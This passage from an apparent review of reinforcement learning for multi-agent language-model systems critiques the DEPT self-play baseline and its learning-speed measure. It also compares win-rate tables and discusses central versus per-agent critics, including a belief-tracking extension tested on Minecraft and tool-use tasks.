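The new baseline is (1 − λ) b_slow + λV. For games with the most common result, V is the highest value the fast average has reached, and for all other games, V is the lowest.

This baseline depends on the result, so it biases the update by design. Suppose nearly all games are draws, λ is 0.8, the slow average is 0 and the fast average has ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. A draw then gets an advantage of −0.72, a win 1.72 and a loss −0.28, so the model learns to favor a rare loss over another draw. This may be useful exploration in a negotiation, but perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, so the same rule would push players away from perfect play.

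Wang and colleagues argue that DEPT restores the gradient by pushing down the common result. But if every game ends the same way, V is the same for all of them, and a constant baseline contributes nothing to the gradient on average. The method therefore needs a few games that end differently.

The gap between the two averages is also a poor measure of learning speed. In the printed algorithm, both averages update after every game, so the average age of their results differs by only 18 games. If wins and losses are equally common, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.5 even when the policy isn't changing. An improvement of 0.1 over 128 games would add only 0.014 to the gap. The gap therefore mostly reflects how varied the results are, which the entropy term already measures.

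The results are nevertheless good. The table gives average win rates for Qwen3-4B-Base against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models.

| Method | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with separate roles | 42.0% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| MARSHAL | 40.9% | 20.7% | 27.7% |
| SPIRAL | 45.9% | 16.8% | 27.7% |
| DEPT | 56.7% | 32.4% | 34.1% |

In Negotiation, Wang and colleagues compared DEPT's final checkpoint with the other methods' best checkpoints, which makes DEPT's lead more convincing. None of these self-play studies measured exploitability in the language games, so we can't tell from the win rates whether the policies were cycling.

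### Bringing the critic back

A learned critic can still be worth using when rewards arrive late. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (2026) trained pairs of language models to write, code and play building games together. It compared a critic-free version of REINFORCE with two actor-critic methods, CoLLM-CC and CoLLM-DC. CoLLM-CC uses one critic that takes both agents' histories as input, while CoLLM-DC gives each agent its own critic.

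All three did about equally well on short tasks with frequent rewards. On tasks with longer interactions or sparse rewards, CoLLM-CC did best. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* attributes REINFORCE's weaker results to low sample efficiency and those of the separate critics to non-stationarity. The second explanation is plausible, since each separate critic has to follow a partner it can't fully observe. But the central critic also has more information, as in the StarCraft comparisons, and that could explain its advantage too.

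The building games are long only in a relative sense, since they last just four turns. Using a critic's estimates in the target also brings back the risk of bias from stale values, which group averages avoid. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, rates designs with a central critic as the most expressive but the hardest to engineer.

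Chen and colleagues built on CoLLM-CC by adding a small recurrent network that keeps track of the task and predicts the partner's next action. During training it learns from labels that draw on information hidden from the agents. Its summary goes to both the actors and the central critic. Over five runs, this improved on the plain central critic in all six two-agent tasks:

| Task | One agent with a critic | Two agents, central critic | Two agents, critic with learned beliefs |
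|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Searching in several languages | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Combining several sources | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operating a simulated phone | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Managing files | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

Predicting only the partner's action helped in every task, raising the bridge-building score to 89.3%. Since the actors received the predictions too, the gains don't necessarily come from more accurate value estimates. The test sets were small, with three maps for bridge building and 13 file-management tasks, and the study included no critic-free method. In two of the tasks, a single agent with a critic beat the pair with the plain central critic. Chen and colleagues attribute the file-management result to the mostly sequential work, which means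 that splitting it between two agents adds handovers without saving much time.
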